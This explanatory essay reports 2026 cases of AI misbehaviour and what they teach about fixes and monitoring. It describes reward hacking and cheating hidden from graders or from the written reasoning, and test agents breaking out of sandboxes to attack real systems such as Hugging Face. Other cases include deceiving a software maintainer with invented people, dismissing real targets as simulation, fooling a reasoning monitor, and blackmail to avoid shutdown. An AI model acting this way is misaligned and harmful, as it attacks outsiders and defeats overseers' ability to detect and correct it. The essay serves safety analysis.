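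Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, which did not contribute to any product, in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention its cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at a roughly constant rate.

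Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start and, given the 26% rise, 1,260 times at the end. The cases it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to 459, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to 801. Someone who read the reasoning carefully could still have caught most of the cheating. Cheating would have grown by about a quarter, but someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought it had fallen by more than half.

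In a milder case, in February 2026, Anthropic was training Mythos Preview when the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers and caveats to its answers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, partly for this reason, and changed the environments before continuing.

### The models that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had switched off the filters that limit the public versions and had told the models to break into something, but they had not told the models to attack anyone real.

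OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on 21 July. Its models were working on *ExploitGym*, the set of 898 software flaws on which Mythos Preview had also been scored. Their test machines had no direct internet connection but could reach an internal server that supplied software. The models used a zero-day in that server to get onto the internet. They then used login details left exposed online and more zero-days to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

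Ordinary lapses made this easier. Many test runs shared one login to the software server, so AI agents that were supposed to work alone could leave one another messages there. OpenAI reports that one of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI's system for monitoring models' reasoning did not cover these tests. The current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

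The agents' own conduct also needs explaining. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the secret code by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Some tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders. A few recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. OpenAI also found that during an earlier training run, the model mainly responsible had increasingly probed systems outside its task and had been rewarded for it.

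After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three incidents in about 141,000 test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found a fourth in August. The models were told they had no internet access, but machines at the testing company Irregular had been connected by mistake. In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The models broke in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website during a test at Irregular, again because of a mistaken connection and a shared name.

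AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its testers deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 actions outside the task, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

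Anthropic came to put more of the blame for its incidents on the models. In July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). In September, after rerunning the models from various points in the incidents and changing what they could see, it concluded that they had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that an internal research model had stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real, but that model carried on in most of the reruns.

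If Anthropic had stopped investigating in July, it would have fixed the network and learned much less about its models.

### What basic measures would have done

Each of these cases had a fairly ordinary remedy, but none of the remedies would have changed how the models behave.

| Case | Basic measure that would probably have prevented it | What it would have left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Stopping the tests at the early warnings until staff understood them | A tendency to cheat, and to persist with tasks that seem impossible |
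| Anthropic's models and Irregular's network | Checking before each test that the network was closed | A tendency to explain away signs that a target is real |
| AISI's agents on the open internet | Limiting connections to approved sites and watching the agents live | A willingness to deceive people in order to finish a task |

Good containment and good model conduct both reduce the number of attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test in 1,000 has an internet connection by mistake, and that a model with such a connection attacks a real system 80% of the time. Developers who run 10,000 tests should expect eight attacks. Halving the number of mistaken connections would reduce that to four, and so would halving the rate at which connected models attack. Developers can probably check connections much sooner than they can change a model's character, so it makes sense to start with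 the connections.

This calculation assumes that the model cannot affect whether there is a way out. That was true of Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's agents made their own way out through a flaw that nobody knew about. The Astra models later took over Zero Energy, AISI's well-defended test network. As models get better at finding such flaws, containment will prevent a smaller share of attacks, and more will depend on how the models behave. OpenAI says security fundamentals such as least privilege are as vital as ever, but warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

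A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it watches. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led it to classify the rest as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Other monitors, including one that blocks attempts to escape from tests, would have caught the incident.

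Another basic measure is to make sure that every task has a solution, which Anthropic now recommends to outside testers. This would remove the situation where OpenAI's agents most often misbehaved. But a task no model has solved can be the best way to discover that a new model is more capable, and ordinary users will sometimes set impossible tasks without knowing it. The measure also would not have prevented all the misbehavior at AISI, where some agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

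Developers have also begun to work on the conduct itself. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. When Anthropic made Mythos 5, it trained one version of the model with early forms of similar training tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored models from 1 (best) to 10 on how far they bent evidence to suit their task. The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with a wider range of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

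Anthropic left a basic safety measure out of Mythos 5 because the measure seemed to make the product less pleasant to use and because Anthropic doubted that it worked. Research on hypothetical future deception had not displaced the measure.

Newer models behave better, though still not well. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 and AISI incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated, so it's hard to tell how they would behave in a real system that they mistook for a simulation.

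### When a fix is evidence about later models

A model can give the right output for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. To find out what it had learned, its designers had to move the coin, because testing it on more levels of the same kind would only have made them more confident.

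The same reasoning applies to a fix for cheating or flattery. Suppose developers think a fix is equally likely to have removed the cause of a fault or only hidden the symptom, and they repeat the test they used in training. If a model would pass that test 95% of the time with the cause removed and 80% of the time with the symptom only hidden, a pass raises their confidence that the cause is gone from 50% to only about 54%. If they instead use a quite different test, which a model would pass 90% of the time with the cause removed but only 20% of the time with the symptom hidden, a pass raises their confidence to about 82%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why passing a varied set of tests is better evidence than a high score on a familiar one.

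By this standard, repairing a training environment so that it no longer rewards cheating is a promising fix, because that reward teaches the model to cheat. In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Jose and Stastny, preventing cheating also prevented misbehaviour in situations unrelated to the programming tasks. Penalising a model for mentioning its cheating is a bad fix, because the model can avoid the penalty without cheating any less. It also makes the model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence.

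An improvement that nobody was aiming for is particularly good evidence that fixing present faults prepares for later ones. Before the incidents, Anthropic had not closely tracked how much its models distorted evidence to suit their tasks. When it later measured this, its newest models did so much less than those from about a year earlier. Developers couldn't have trained the models to pass a test that didn't yet exist, so other improvements in training probably had a deeper effect. The trend wasn't steady, though, since Mythos 5 scored worse than the earlier Mythos Preview.

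A fix also has to last through any later training. In August 2026, Anthropic reported promising results from using AI agents to find remedies for alignment failures, but it had not tested whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study of a different method, in which developers teach good behaviour earlier in training. The method's effects often disappeared after later training and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

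Fixing one fault doesn't reveal which others a more capable model will have. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) described four more failures in newer models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. A developer who had trained a model only to refuse blackmail would have had little reason to expect it to avoid these too.

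Later models may differ most from present ones in their ability to recognise tests. In the example above, the new test was informative because a model with a hidden fault would usually fail it. A more capable model that recognised the test and behaved well throughout might pass 90% of the time with or without the fault. The developers' confidence would then stay at 50%, however many such tests they ran. They would need evidence that depends less on how the model behaves when tested, such as measurements of its internal activity. Researchers can begin to develop such measurements on today's models, but they have to set out to look for deception.
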